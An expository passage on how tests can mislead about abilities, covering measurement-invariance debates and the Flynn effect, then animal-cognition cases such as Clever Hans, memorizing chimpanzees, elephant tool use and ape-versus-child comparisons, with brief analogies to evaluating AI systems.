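Two groups can have identical item parameters even though their members reach their answers in different ways. This is possible because of what the models describe, which *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) examines in detail.

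Suppose a model gives people at John's level of ability a 70% chance of solving an item. This could mean that John would succeed 70% of the time if he could take the item repeatedly, with his memory of it wiped after each attempt. It could also mean that 70% of the people at his level would always solve it and the other 30% never would. Either way, about 70% of them solve the item when they take it once. Since nobody can wipe memories this way, we can't test the assumption that the model holds within each person.

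Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a latent variable can explain differences between people, but that the usual models don't support the claim that a person's level of it caused their answers. They imagine Einstein continuing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He looks at the numbers, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two, perhaps remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. This account includes perception, memory and insight, but no further step at which general intelligence acts. Intelligence summarizes how people differ. Two equally intelligent people may fail the same item for different reasons, one because he can't remember the pattern and the other because he can't rotate a shape in his mind.

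They compare the mistake to a common one about heritability. Genes may account for 90% of the variation in height across a population, but it doesn't follow that 90% of any one person's height is genetic.

A simulation by Molenaar and others, which Borsboom and colleagues describe, suggests that finding a structure across many people does not make a similar structure likely within each of them. Each simulated person had their own model, with one, two or more latent variables. When the researchers analyzed everyone together at a single point in time, a model with only one or two latent variables fit very well, even if most of the simulated people had a different structure.

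The philosophical part of the argument is contested. Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom acknowledged in his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), that the objection spelled out how strong the assumptions behind these models are. But even if Weinberger is right, an invariance check would not show that two groups share a process, because it uses only the pattern of answers across respondents.

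Suppose there are 500 systems like the planner and 500 like the recaller, with a range of abilities in each group. Long puzzles are harder to plan, and they may also be rarer in the text that the recallers learned from, in which case both groups would find the same puzzles hard. If the rest of the pattern matched too, the test would pass at every level of invariance, although the planners and recallers work quite differently. To expose the difference, the examiner would need items that are easy for one process and hard for the other, such as short puzzles with a layout that appears nowhere in the training text. Without such items, equal parameters are only weak evidence that the two groups solve the puzzles in the same way.

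### Enough respondents, with enough variation

An invariance check needs respondents who differ in ability. In the factor model, if everyone in a group has the same ability, the covariance of any two parts of the test is zero, whatever their loadings are. For example, two parts might have loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 and residual variances of 0.36 and 0.64. If ability has a standard deviation of 1 in the group, their correlation is 0.48. If the standard deviation is only 0.2, the correlation is about 0.04. With 100 respondents, the standard error of a correlation this small is about 0.1, and it would take roughly 2,700 respondents for the correlation to be two standard errors above zero.

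The groups' abilities must also overlap. If the weakest member of one group outscores the strongest member of the other, the Mantel-Haenszel method can't be used, because it compares members of the two groups who have similar scores. An IRT model may still produce an answer, but that answer will depend heavily on the assumed shape of the item curves.

Small samples make passing too easy. The last section's Mantel-Haenszel example had 100 respondents from each group in each score band, and chi-square was about 18. With 10 instead of 100 and the same percentages, the odds ratio is still 2.67, but chi-square is only about 1, which is too low to be significant. The puzzle would pass even though the data would give no reason to think it fair.

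Finally, the result applies to a particular population. The parameters describe how answers vary among, say, Dutch adults, and may change if researchers recruit only university students. The strictest formal definition also requires invariance across every possible grouping, including ones nobody has recorded, and no check can cover them all.

### Rising IQ scores

In many countries, average scores on intelligence tests rose for much of the twentieth century, often by about three IQ points per decade. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. If the tests are invariant across generations, the gains reflect increases in the abilities the tests measure. In *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked five tests for this invariance by comparing people who took the same test at different dates.

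| Respondents | Earlier testing | Later testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch adults | 1967–68 | 1998–99 |
| Danish military draftees | 1988 | 1998 |
| Dutch high school students | 1984 | 1994–95 |
| Dutch children | 1981–82 | 1992–93 |
| Estonian children | 1934–36 | 1997–98 |

An intelligence test has several subtests, such as vocabulary and pattern completion. If invariance holds, a rise in the ability they measure should raise each subtest's average score in proportion to its loading. Suppose three subtests measure one ability, with loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. If the ability rises by 5 units and nothing else changes, the average scores should rise by 4, 3 and 2.5 points. If they instead rise by 4, 3 and 6 points, the third subtest has gained 3.5 points that the ability doesn't explain. A model with equal intercepts can't account for these extra points, so it fits badly.

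Invariance between the earlier and later groups failed for all five tests. Wicherts and colleagues concluded that increases in the latent variables could not fully explain the gains. On some subtests, equally able people from the two generations would be expected to score differently, so the same IQ score doesn't mean quite the same thing in both.

The failed check doesn't show that abilities stayed the same, since part of the gain may well be real. The extra points on a subtest could come from a greater willingness to guess, but also from a narrower skill that schools now teach better, as with reading and the word problem. A pass wouldn't have proved that the whole gain was real, either. If general familiarity with tests had raised scores on the three subtests by 4, 3 and 2.5 points, the result would have looked the same as a rise in ability.

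Comparisons between generations do sometimes pass an invariance check. On Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns, data from 1,223 German speakers tested in 2001, 2011, 2018 and 2024 were invariant across those years. Scores were flat for the first decade and then rose.

### Do researchers need invariance to compare groups?

Most psychometricians say that valid comparisons require invariance. In *Does strict invariance matter?*, Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023) agree, but they argue that the usual requirement, scalar invariance, is too weak for items marked right or wrong. They find that with such items it is not enough even for comparing latent means.

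Robitzsch and Lüdtke argued in 2023 that invariance isn't a prerequisite for comparing groups. When it holds, the gap between two groups is the same on every item, once the items are on a common scale. When it doesn't, the gap varies from item to item, but researchers can still average it, much as they can average a drug's effect across patients who respond differently. Invariance would also ensure that any subset of the items gave the same result, but they think this is irrelevant if everyone takes the same fixed test. They add that dropping items because they show differential item functioning (DIF) may remove part of what the test was designed to measure.

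They are also skeptical of the usual remedies, such as partial invariance. In the earlier example, five items had DIF of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 logits in favor of the focal group. The two groups have equal ability if the median item sets the scale, but the focal group is 0.28 logits ahead if all five items count equally. The last section's answer, equal ability, rests on the assumption that the fourth and fifth items are biased. If those items instead reflect a real strength in planning, the 0.28-logit lead is the better answer.

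Statistically, the median suits a test in which a few items deviate greatly, while the average suits one with many small deviations in both directions. With only a handful of items, researchers can't tell which pattern a test has, though Robitzsch and Lüdtke say the second is much more common in their experience with long cognitive tests. Simulations don't settle the question either, because whoever writes the simulation decides what the true difference is. Partial invariance has another drawback with three or more groups, because it may compare Poland with Germany on one set of items and Poland with Austria on another. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would rather weight all items equally and remove one only if there is a reason beyond the statistics to think it unfair. They still want translations to be equivalent.

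A strong reply is that the causes of non-invariance matter. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* represents invariance with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An item is invariant if group membership affects the answer only through the construct, and non-invariant if there is also a direct arrow from the group to the answer. Averaging the items combines the two effects into one number. That may be enough to describe who scored higher, but a researcher who wants to know whether a planning course or a better translation would close the gap has to separate the two effects.

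Robitzsch and Lüdtke question whether it makes sense to contrast "true differences" with "measurement differences", because we know the latent variable only through measurements. Borsboom and colleagues had defended such a contrast in 2003. They argued that test theory is used to calculate how likely we are to rank John above Jane by mistake, and there can only be a mistake if one of them really is higher. Robitzsch and Lüdtke could answer that the construct is whatever the fixed test measures. A group's lead would then be a fact about that test and would give less reason to expect a lead on a different test of planning.

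A related dispute concerns surveys of values in different countries. In *Non-invariance: An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, Welzel and colleagues (2023) argued that non-invariance makes no difference to how well an index of values relates to other variables. Meuleman and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that validating an index by these relationships already assumes the scores are comparable, and gave two examples in which violations of invariance substantially distorted the conclusions. Their objection seems right for comparisons of national averages. If a translation error happened to raise scores mainly in rich countries, the index would correlate more strongly with wealth, and the error would look like evidence of validity. Welzel and colleagues responded in *Against the mainstream* (2023), maintaining that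 an index should be judged by its power to explain and predict.

Much of the disagreement depends on what the comparison is for. Comparing averages over a fixed set of items is a reasonable way to tell which group did better on them, and it doesn't require invariance. Attributing the gap between those averages to ability, or expecting it to reappear on other items, requires more evidence.

Robitzsch and Lüdtke suggest reporting non-invariance as an additional source of uncertainty. The five DIF values have a standard deviation of about 0.39. If we treat the puzzles as a random sample from a larger pool, the average gap of 0.28 logits has a standard error of $0.39/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.17$, which testing more people would not reduce. This standard error helps predict how the groups will do on more puzzles from the same pool, but it doesn't account for bias that affects every puzzle equally, which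 Robitzsch and Lüdtke agree these checks typically can't detect.

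## How can an animal pass a test without the ability being tested?

An invariance check needs many respondents, and it uses only the pattern of their answers. Psychologists who study animals often have only a few subjects, or just one. They can't fit a factor model to a single horse, but they can change the test and see whether the horse still passes. If two explanations of its success predict different results under the new conditions, a few dozen trials may show which is wrong.

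### Clever Hans

In 1904, visitors came to a courtyard in northern Berlin to watch a horse named Hans answer questions. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had spent four years teaching him with elementary school methods. Hans answered mainly by tapping his right forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also seemed to tell the time, spell words using a numbered table of letters, and pick out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14, according to *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911).

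Many people suspected a trick, but von Osten charged no admission, and Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. In September 1904 a commission investigated. Its 13 members included a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They each watched a different part of von Osten's body while Hans worked, and they saw no signals. In their statement, they ruled out deliberate signals and familiar kinds of unintentional ones, and called for a serious investigation. Many readers took the statement to mean that Hans could think, though the commission had set out only to determine whether anyone was cheating.

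Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran the main experiments that autumn. He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. In the reading test, for example, he showed Hans a number card that nobody else could see, then repeated the trial with a questioner who knew the number. In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum.

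| Task | Right when the questioner knew the answer | Right when the questioner didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Because Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial, he could rule out tiredness or a bad mood as the reason for the failures. Von Osten already had another explanation, which was that Hans played pranks on questioners he could tell were ignorant because he had lost respect for them. The horse's admirers had therefore seen some of these failures before and attributed them to his personality.

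Next, Pfungst varied whether Hans could see the questioner, who now always knew the answer. With large blinders on, Hans got 2 of 35 trials right when the questioner was out of sight. He got 89% of 56 trials right when he could see the questioner with the blinders still on, so discomfort didn't explain his failures. In another 11 trials, nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

An earlier version of this experiment could easily have led to the wrong conclusion. Von Osten had supplied smaller blinders, and Hans kept trying to peer around them. Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly couldn't see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 in which he might have. Anyone who counted those 39 trials as "not seen" would have concluded that Hans was right more than half the time without seeing the questioner.

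Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, they relaxed, their heads jerked up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he leaned forward without asking anything, Hans tapped. If he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Pfungst also reports that questioners could stand with their back to Hans and still get the right answer, so he did not need to see their faces. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, repeats a common version of the story in which he read people's faces.

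The questioners didn't know they were doing any of this. Pfungst himself gave the cue for some time before he discovered it. He noticed that Hans answered correctly only when Pfungst was tense as he waited for the final tap. The tension built up in his head and neck as the count approached the number, then suddenly released. To see whether other people did the same, he took the horse's place in a laboratory. Each of 25 people thought of a number while he tapped with his hand, and he stopped when he saw a movement. All but two made the same kind of movement, usually by less than a millimeter, and few noticed themselves doing it. Stumpf concluded that von Osten had accidentally trained Hans to watch his posture by rewarding correct answers with bread and carrots.

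The horse's errors also fit this explanation. In the first half of Pfungst's own trials, Hans got the number 2 right 92% of the time, and his success fell steadily to 53% for the number 7, as it might for a child learning to count. But Hans got the number 1 right only 49% of the time, and a child who can count to 4 shouldn't find 1 harder than 6. Pfungst thought that a questioner who had only just begun to concentrate couldn't relax quickly enough to stop the horse after one tap. With practice he raised the figure to 92%, so the difficulty had come from the questioner, not the horse.

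### Memorizing the answers

An animal can also pass without any help from people. In a *matching-to-sample* test, it sees a sample picture and must choose the same picture from several options. In 1967 Farrer trained three chimpanzees on such a test. *Principles of Animal Cognition for LLM Evaluations*, a position paper by Rane and colleagues (2025) on what AI researchers can learn from animal research, reports that the chimpanzees got more than 90% right.

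Bruner, Bogo and Gallegos (1975), in *Picture Memory (Pseudomatching) in the Rhesus Monkey*, explain how the chimpanzees passed the test. Farrer had used 24 problems, and each one always showed the same four options in the same positions, with the same one correct. When he left out the sample, the chimpanzees still chose correctly, because they had memorized which picture to press in each display. Shuffling the order of the problems made no difference, but replacing the symbols with their mirror images lowered the chimpanzees' scores. That change should hardly matter to an animal that compares pictures.

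Bruner and colleagues then found both strategies in a single species. They trained 21 rhesus monkeys on 40 fixed problems with two options each. On trials without a sample, 11 monkeys still chose well, so they had memorized the answers. The other 10 didn't, so they had learned to match. Both groups needed about the same number of trials to become accurate. Their ordinary scores didn't show which strategy a monkey used, much as with the recaller and the planner in the warehouse example.

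An animal can pass by memorizing only some of the problems. A monkey that has memorized 14 of the 40 problems and guesses on the other 26 will get about 27 right. Guessing alone would produce a score that high less than 2% of the time.

To prevent memorization, Bruner and colleagues *counterbalanced* the problems. Each picture in a pair was the right answer on some trials and the wrong one on others, and it appeared equally often on the left and the right, so the display alone gave no clue to the answer. None of the 13 monkeys trained only on these problems showed more signs of memorization than chance would produce. The monkeys that had memorized the earlier problems switched to matching and became as accurate as the others, so their earlier reliance on memory did not mean that they were unable to match.

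Pigeons seem to make a similar switch when the number of pictures grows. Bodily and colleagues (2008) first trained pigeons to match three pictures. The birds learned these but were right only 50% of the time with new pictures, which is chance. The researchers then doubled the training set eight times, to 768 pictures, and tested the birds on new pictures at each stage. *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons*, a later study that used these birds, reports that by the end they were right on more than 80% of trials with new pictures, as often as with familiar ones. Rane and colleagues interpret this as a change from memorization to a general rule. If they are right, a high score on the familiar pictures reflected memory at first and matching later, in the same bird on the same task.

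*Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) recommends concluding that an animal has learned a rule only if it does as well on new items as on familiar ones. Beating chance on the new items is weaker evidence, since a bird might get some new pictures right just because they look like old ones.

### Separating number from size

Sometimes a second property of the test pictures rises and falls with the one being tested. Suppose a monkey learns to tell the faces of a die apart. It may be responding to the number of spots, but a face with more spots also has more black on it, so the monkey could succeed by judging the amount of black.

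Brannon and Terrace (2000) faced this problem when they studied whether macaques perceive number. Rane and colleagues describe how they dealt with it. First they kept the total area of the shapes constant so that the monkeys couldn't use it as a cue, but this made the size of each spot a cue. If the total area is 12 square centimeters, each of three spots covers 4 and each of six spots covers only 2, so a monkey could learn that smaller spots mean a larger number. Brannon and Terrace therefore needed another set of pictures in which spot size varied nearly at random. In all, they used seven sets, each designed to rule out a different way of succeeding without perceiving number.

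It isn't possible to hold everything except number constant at once. For $n$ round spots with total area $A$, the combined length of their edges is

$$2\sqrt{\pi A n}.$$

If the total area is fixed, four spots have twice as much edge as one. An experimenter could fix the total edge length instead, but then the total area would shrink as the number of spots grew. Researchers can solve this by using several sets of stimuli, so that each unwanted cue is misleading or uninformative in at least one set. A monkey that relies on area should do badly when area is uninformative, while one that perceives number should do well on every set. Researchers have to check the results for each set separately, because good results on six sets could hide a failure on the seventh.

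### Do babies prefer helpers?

Researchers who study infants reason the same way, and a dispute Mitchell recounts shows how long this reasoning can take. In 2007 a team led by Hamlin reported that babies as young as six months prefer those who help others. The babies watched wooden shapes with googly eyes. A circle tried to climb a hill and kept sliding back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the babies could reach for the triangle or the square, almost all chose the helper.

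The team had run control experiments to test some simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement, and the babies showed no clear preference in them. But in 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, while nothing bounced in the other scene, so the babies might just have liked bouncing. They tested three versions of the show, with bouncing only after helping, only after hindering, or after both. The babies preferred the character from the scene with bouncing, and when both scenes had it, they split about evenly.

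Hamlin replied in 2015 with new experiments, which suggested that the 2012 scenes differed from the originals in ways that might have kept babies from seeing that the circle was trying to reach the top. If so, they would have had no reason to see the triangle as helping, and might have chosen based on the bouncing instead. The 2012 result would then be weak evidence of how babies respond when they do understand the scene.

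In 2024, researchers at 37 laboratories repeated the original study with many more babies and found no significant preference for the helper. This is strong evidence against the original claim, and the earlier papers may have offered explanations for an effect that was small or absent. Babies may still be able to tell helping from hindering, because a baby could see the difference and have no preference about which shape to hold.

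### Is the simpler explanation better?

Researchers often have two explanations that both fit the data. A traditional way to choose between them is Morgan's canon, which the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in the 1890s. Under this rule, researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain what it did. They should therefore prefer the explanation that Hans noticed head movements to the explanation that he added fractions.

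To apply the canon, researchers need to know which faculties are higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* reports that they have variously ranked sensation below concepts, automatic responses below conscious thought, and *associative learning* below reasoning. An animal learns by association when it links two events, or an action and its result. Pavlov's dogs, for example, came to salivate at a bell that had repeatedly come before food. All of these rankings are disputed. Some models of associative learning can now reproduce behavior that psychologists usually count as reasoning, so association and reasoning may not be real alternatives.

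Simplicity can also favor either side. Some experiments suggest that chimpanzees have a *theory of mind*, meaning that they understand something about what others see, know or want. Skeptics reply that chimpanzees have only learned rules about how others behave. A single such rule looks simpler than a theory of mind, but Tomasello and Call point out that skeptics need a separate rule for each experimental result, while a theory of mind would explain them all.

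Farrer's chimpanzees pose the same puzzle. One matching rule is simpler to state than 24 memorized answers, but memory would usually count as the lower faculty. A researcher who followed the canon would have guessed correctly that the chimpanzees had memorized the answers, but would have been wrong about 10 of the 21 rhesus monkeys. In both cases, the trials without a sample showed which explanation was right without any need for the canon.

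Critics also think the canon biases research against animals. Researchers sometimes call associative learning the "null hypothesis", as if they had to believe it until the evidence ruled it out. In statistics, a null hypothesis has this status because the design of the experiment lets researchers calculate how often chance alone would produce the result. No such calculation supports a preference for associative learning. The philosophers Andrews and Huss argue that skeptics must therefore justify making it the default.

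One reason they could give is that associative learning is very common among animals, so it is a good first guess for any species. Mikhalevich, another philosopher, objects that this may be circular, because associative learning will look more common than it is if researchers count every ambiguous result as an example of it. Buckner adds that people tend to judge animals against an exaggerated picture of human intelligence, even though people also rely on simple, unconscious processes much of the time.

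Still, the canon guards against a real tendency to interpret behavior in human terms. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people watched a film of moving geometric shapes, and almost all of them described the shapes in human terms, such as fighting or chasing. Von Osten showed a similar tendency when he went back to believing in his horse the day after it failed the first tests with blinders.

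Morgan himself rejected simplicity as a reason for choosing between explanations. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich argue that he reasoned from evolution instead, holding that higher faculties develop from lower ones and should be rarer, so a researcher should start by considering them less likely. This version is easier to defend because it treats the canon as a starting estimate that evidence can change. It also gives no reason to stop at the lower explanation when an experiment could test it against the higher one.

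### What does a control rule out?

A control experiment tests a particular alternative explanation. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those alternatives were. The support can be strong, but it is limited by which alternatives the researchers thought of. The 1904 commission looked for the signals that animal trainers used and correctly reported that there were none. But the horse was responding to smaller movements than the ones its members were looking for, and Stumpf had doubted that a horse could see anything an experienced circus manager would miss.

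Pfungst had a more systematic plan. If the blinders had made no difference, he would have tested hearing, then smell and touch, and he even allowed for an unknown sense. Once he had found the head movement, he could also use it to make Hans give any answer he liked, right or wrong. This was direct evidence for his explanation that didn't depend on his having listed every alternative.

Such direct evidence is harder to get for a general ability, so researchers may have to rule out alternative explanations one by one. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes early work in which researchers trained pigeons to match red and green, then tested them on yellow and blue. The birds did fairly well, as if they had learned a rule. But pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they may have responded to the new colors as if they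 were the old ones. A further study avoided this problem by training pigeons on a circle and a cross, then testing them on red and green. The birds again did well, but pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly even without earlier training, so they may have learned the new task from scratch.

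## How can an animal fail a test of an ability it has?

Pigeons that fail to match new colors may still have learned a matching rule. Almost every test has auxiliary demands, such as seeing the materials, wanting the reward and making the right movements, and trouble with any of these can look like a missing ability. Researchers respond as they do to a suspicious success, by changing the test and trying again. But after a failure it is harder to know when to stop, because something else might always have caused it.

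### Dogs and hidden toys

Object permanence is the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget studied how infants develop it, and researchers later adapted his tasks for animals. In a *visible displacement* task, a dog watches someone put a toy behind one of several screens. In an *invisible displacement* task, the experimenter puts the toy in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there, and then shows the dog the empty container. To find the toy by reasoning, the dog has to infer that the toy was taken out behind the screen.

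Dogs do well when the displacement is visible. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) describes a long dispute over whether they can also solve invisible displacement tasks. Early experiments seemed to show that adult dogs could, which would put them at the top of Piaget's scale for infants, but later experimenters were more doubtful. In 2004 Collier-Baker, Davis and Suddendorf found that dogs succeeded only if the container ended up next to the correct hiding place. A dog could therefore find the toy by searching near the container, without knowing how the toy got there.

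In 2014 Müller and colleagues used a container in visible displacement tasks, which dogs normally solve, and the dogs did worse. The container seems to draw their attention away from the toy, so some dogs that understand the invisible version may still fail it when the container isn't next to the right screen. A container next to the right screen also makes the results misleading, because it helps dogs that don't understand the task.

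Another way to move a hidden object is to rotate its hiding place. Miller and colleagues, in *Object permanence in dogs*, put a treat in one of two boxes at the ends of a beam, then turned the beam. The dogs found the treat after a quarter turn but not after a half turn. A half turn swaps the boxes, so a dog that goes back to where it saw the treat disappear will choose the wrong one. After a quarter turn, neither box is in its old place, and the old location no longer distracts the dog. In later work by the same group, some dogs did just as well when they had to wait before searching. This task is easier than Piaget's, though, because the treat never leaves its box and the dog only has to track the box.

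Zentall and Pattison (2016), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, conclude from such results that dogs can understand invisible displacement. They also cite experiments that measure dogs' reactions to seemingly impossible events, much like the infant experiments with floating objects. This method's results are not always consistent. In one experiment, female dogs seemed surprised when an object changed size while hidden and males did not, but two other teams found no such sex difference. A review by Jaakkola concluded that only great apes had shown that they understand invisible displacement.

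Early studies of object permanence in dogs reported success, and researchers still disagree about the invisible version. Voudouris and colleagues say instead that early studies wrongly concluded that dogs lacked the ability and that better tests later revealed it. The 2014 result does show that a dog's failure on the standard task is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

### An elephant and a plastic cube

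In experiments by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to get bananas that were out of reach. Köhler thought they had solved the problem by *insight*, meaning suddenly and without trial and error. Elephants had done poorly on such tests. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant* (2011), Foerder, Galloway and colleagues gave bamboo sticks to three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington and put fruit outside the bars of their enclosure. None of them tried to reach the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves and hit the walls.

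The researchers then moved outdoors and hung branches of fruit from a cable, too high for an elephant to reach. They again provided sticks, and also something sturdy to stand on, which for Kandula, a seven-year-old male, was a plastic cube about 60 centimeters high. For six sessions he sniffed and reached toward the food but never moved the cube toward it. In the seventh, he rolled the cube under a branch, put his front feet on it and pulled the branch down. The next day he used the cube nine times, for other things besides the fruit, such as blossoms on a nearby tree. Later he fetched it from a passage that he could not see into when he entered the yard. When the researchers took the cube away, he stood on a tractor tire or a large ball instead.

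Foerder and colleagues think that earlier tests wrongly treated the trunk as a hand. An elephant looking for food uses the tip of its trunk to smell and feel. To hold a stick, it curls the tip backward and may close it, so it can no longer smell or feel the food it is trying to reach. Standing on a cube leaves the tip open and brings it closer to the food. In a large review of tool use by elephants, the researchers found only one report of an elephant getting food with a tool held in its trunk.

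This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. Kandula had played with the cube before, for example, so he may have preferred it for other reasons. The explanation also doesn't account for the two females, who had a metal tub to stand on and training in pushing large objects, yet in 28 sessions never moved the tub to reach the food. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved objects and stood on them to reach things several times when she was young, which suggests she had the skill at the time. Nobody knows why she didn't use it in the experiment.

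Whether Kandula had an insight is also debatable. Pigeons have learned to use a box to reach something, and the researchers who trained them thought ordinary conditioning could explain this behavior. Nobody had trained Kandula to combine pushing an object with standing on it, but he had done each separately. However he found the solution, his failure with sticks did not mean he could not use a tool to get food.

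### Hunger, eyesight and other excuses

Psychologists call influences such as perception, motivation and motor skill *contextual variables*. They make it difficult to compare species, because a goldfish that learns more slowly than a rat may simply be less hungry or see the test materials less clearly. In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, Macphail (1987) argued that experiments had not shown any difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. He proposed that researchers accept, as the null hypothesis, that there is no difference until somebody found one that contextual variables couldn't explain.

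Researchers can't solve the problem by making the conditions equal, because a day without food affects a rat and a goldfish differently, and there is no common scale on which to make them equally hungry. The psychologist M. E. Bitterman proposed varying the conditions instead. If goldfish fail a task at several levels of hunger, from slight to extreme, then hunger probably isn't the reason. Researchers can do the same with the size of the reward or the brightness of the lights. Bitterman also wanted to compare how each species' performance changes with conditions, not just how many errors it makes.

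Bitterman applied this approach to *serial reversal*. An animal learns which of two options brings food, and then the experimenter repeatedly switches which one does. Rats usually adjust faster with each switch. Bitterman concluded that goldfish never improve in this way, and he sorted other species into "ratlike" and "fishlike". Turtles were ratlike when the options differed in position and fishlike when they differed in appearance. He later retracted the conclusion about goldfish because they did improve under different training conditions. His method had worked as intended, but he had not yet tried those conditions when he drew his original conclusion.

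Researchers who vary the test conditions to find out why an animal failed have no natural point at which to stop. Testing five levels of each of four variables takes only 20 conditions if they change one variable at a time. If the animal needs the right combination, such as bright light together with a small reward, there are $5^4 = 625$ conditions to try, and the animal may still fail because of a fifth variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the general problem, which is that when a prediction fails, researchers can either reject the hypothesis or keep it and blame a background assumption, such as the assumption that the test was suitable. No number of failures can therefore prove that a species lacks an ability, although one well-controlled success can refute that claim.

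This doesn't make all failures equally uninformative. How much one should count depends on how likely the animal would be to fail if it had the ability. Suppose researchers think it is 50% likely that a species has some ability, and that an animal without it would fail the test 95% of the time. If an animal with the ability would fail only 10% of the time, then after a failure the probability that the species has it is

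$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10}{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 10\%.$$

If the test is so awkward that an animal with the ability would fail it 70% of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the animal has the ability only to about 42%.

Researchers therefore need evidence that the animals can cope with the rest of the test, and sometimes the test results provide it. In one experiment, rats had to choose the odd object out, and each set of objects stayed the same for five trials. On the first trial with a new set, the rats did no better than chance, so they apparently hadn't learned to pick the odd one. By the second trial, they did better than chance. They could evidently see the objects, make the choice and learn from the reward, so poor eyesight, clumsiness or lack of interest could not explain their failures on the first trial.

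An excuse for a failure is also more convincing if it leads to a new prediction. In experiments from the 1990s, chimpanzees begged for food from people who couldn't see them, as if they didn't understand what others see. Some researchers suspected that begging from humans was unnatural for chimpanzees, who would do better when competing for food. In 2000 Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one, and the low-ranking animal preferred food that its rival couldn't see. If it had shown no preference, the excuse would have been much less convincing.

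### Comparing apes with children

In 2007 Herrmann and colleagues published the *Primate Cognition Test Battery*, a set of 16 tasks. Some concern the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the larger quantity. Others are social, such as following a person's gaze or using a pointing gesture to find food. The team tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68%. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74% and the apes about 35%. The researchers took this as evidence that humans have evolved special social skills.

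Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, object that such comparisons confound species with upbringing. They examined nine reports in which children outperformed apes or researchers otherwise credited children with a better understanding of other minds. In every case, only the apes were in cages. The apes had mostly grown up in institutions, while the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. Researchers recruited the children mainly through advertisements but took whatever apes were available. The procedures also differed, and in eight of the nine reports the ages of the two groups did not overlap.

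Some of these differences seem to matter a great deal. In a study by van der Goot and colleagues, one-year-olds were less than 2 meters from the toys, while apes were 6 meters from the food. About half of the children pointed from where they were, while all the apes first moved as close to the food as they could. When Leavens and others put food at roughly the children's distance from 166 chimpanzees, about half signaled from where they were. In another study, children were better on average than apes at using a pointing gesture, but the two apes that had grown up in human homes or similar settings did about as well as the children.

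Leavens and colleagues compare this work with the intelligence tests that the US Army gave recruits during the First World War. Immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher. The obvious explanation was that they knew more English and were more familiar with American customs, but the psychologist Carl Brigham attributed the difference to a decline in the quality of immigrants. He later withdrew his conclusions.

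Herrmann's results suggest that cages, age or a general lack of interest did not lower the apes' scores, since any of these should also have made the chimpanzees do worse than the children on the physical tasks, and they did not. Evidence about cages is mixed. Clark and Leavens (2019), in *Testing dogs in ape-like conditions*, tested dogs on pointing gestures with and without the barrier of a child's playpen. When the same dogs took both versions, the barrier made no difference to their use of the gesture, though they more often made no choice when it was there. When different dogs took each version, those behind the barrier did no better than chance.

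The reply is less effective against the complaint about upbringing, because years of seeing people point could improve performance on social tasks without affecting the physical ones. In 2011 Russell and colleagues gave tasks from the battery to apes that had grown up with rich human communication. These apes did better than apes with a standard captive upbringing, especially on communication, and their scores were similar to those of Herrmann's children. Few such apes exist, so the evidence is limited, but it considerably weakens the original explanation. Species may still differ in how easily they acquire these skills, and researchers can't settle this by raising children the way zoos raise apes.

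### Judging animals by an inflated picture of people

Even if the procedures match, researchers can set the standard for success too high. In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Buckner calls one version of this mistake *anthropofabulation*, the habit of defining an ability by an exaggerated idea of how well people typically perform. Following Morgan's canon, the rule of preferring explanations that involve lower faculties, does not prevent this mistake.

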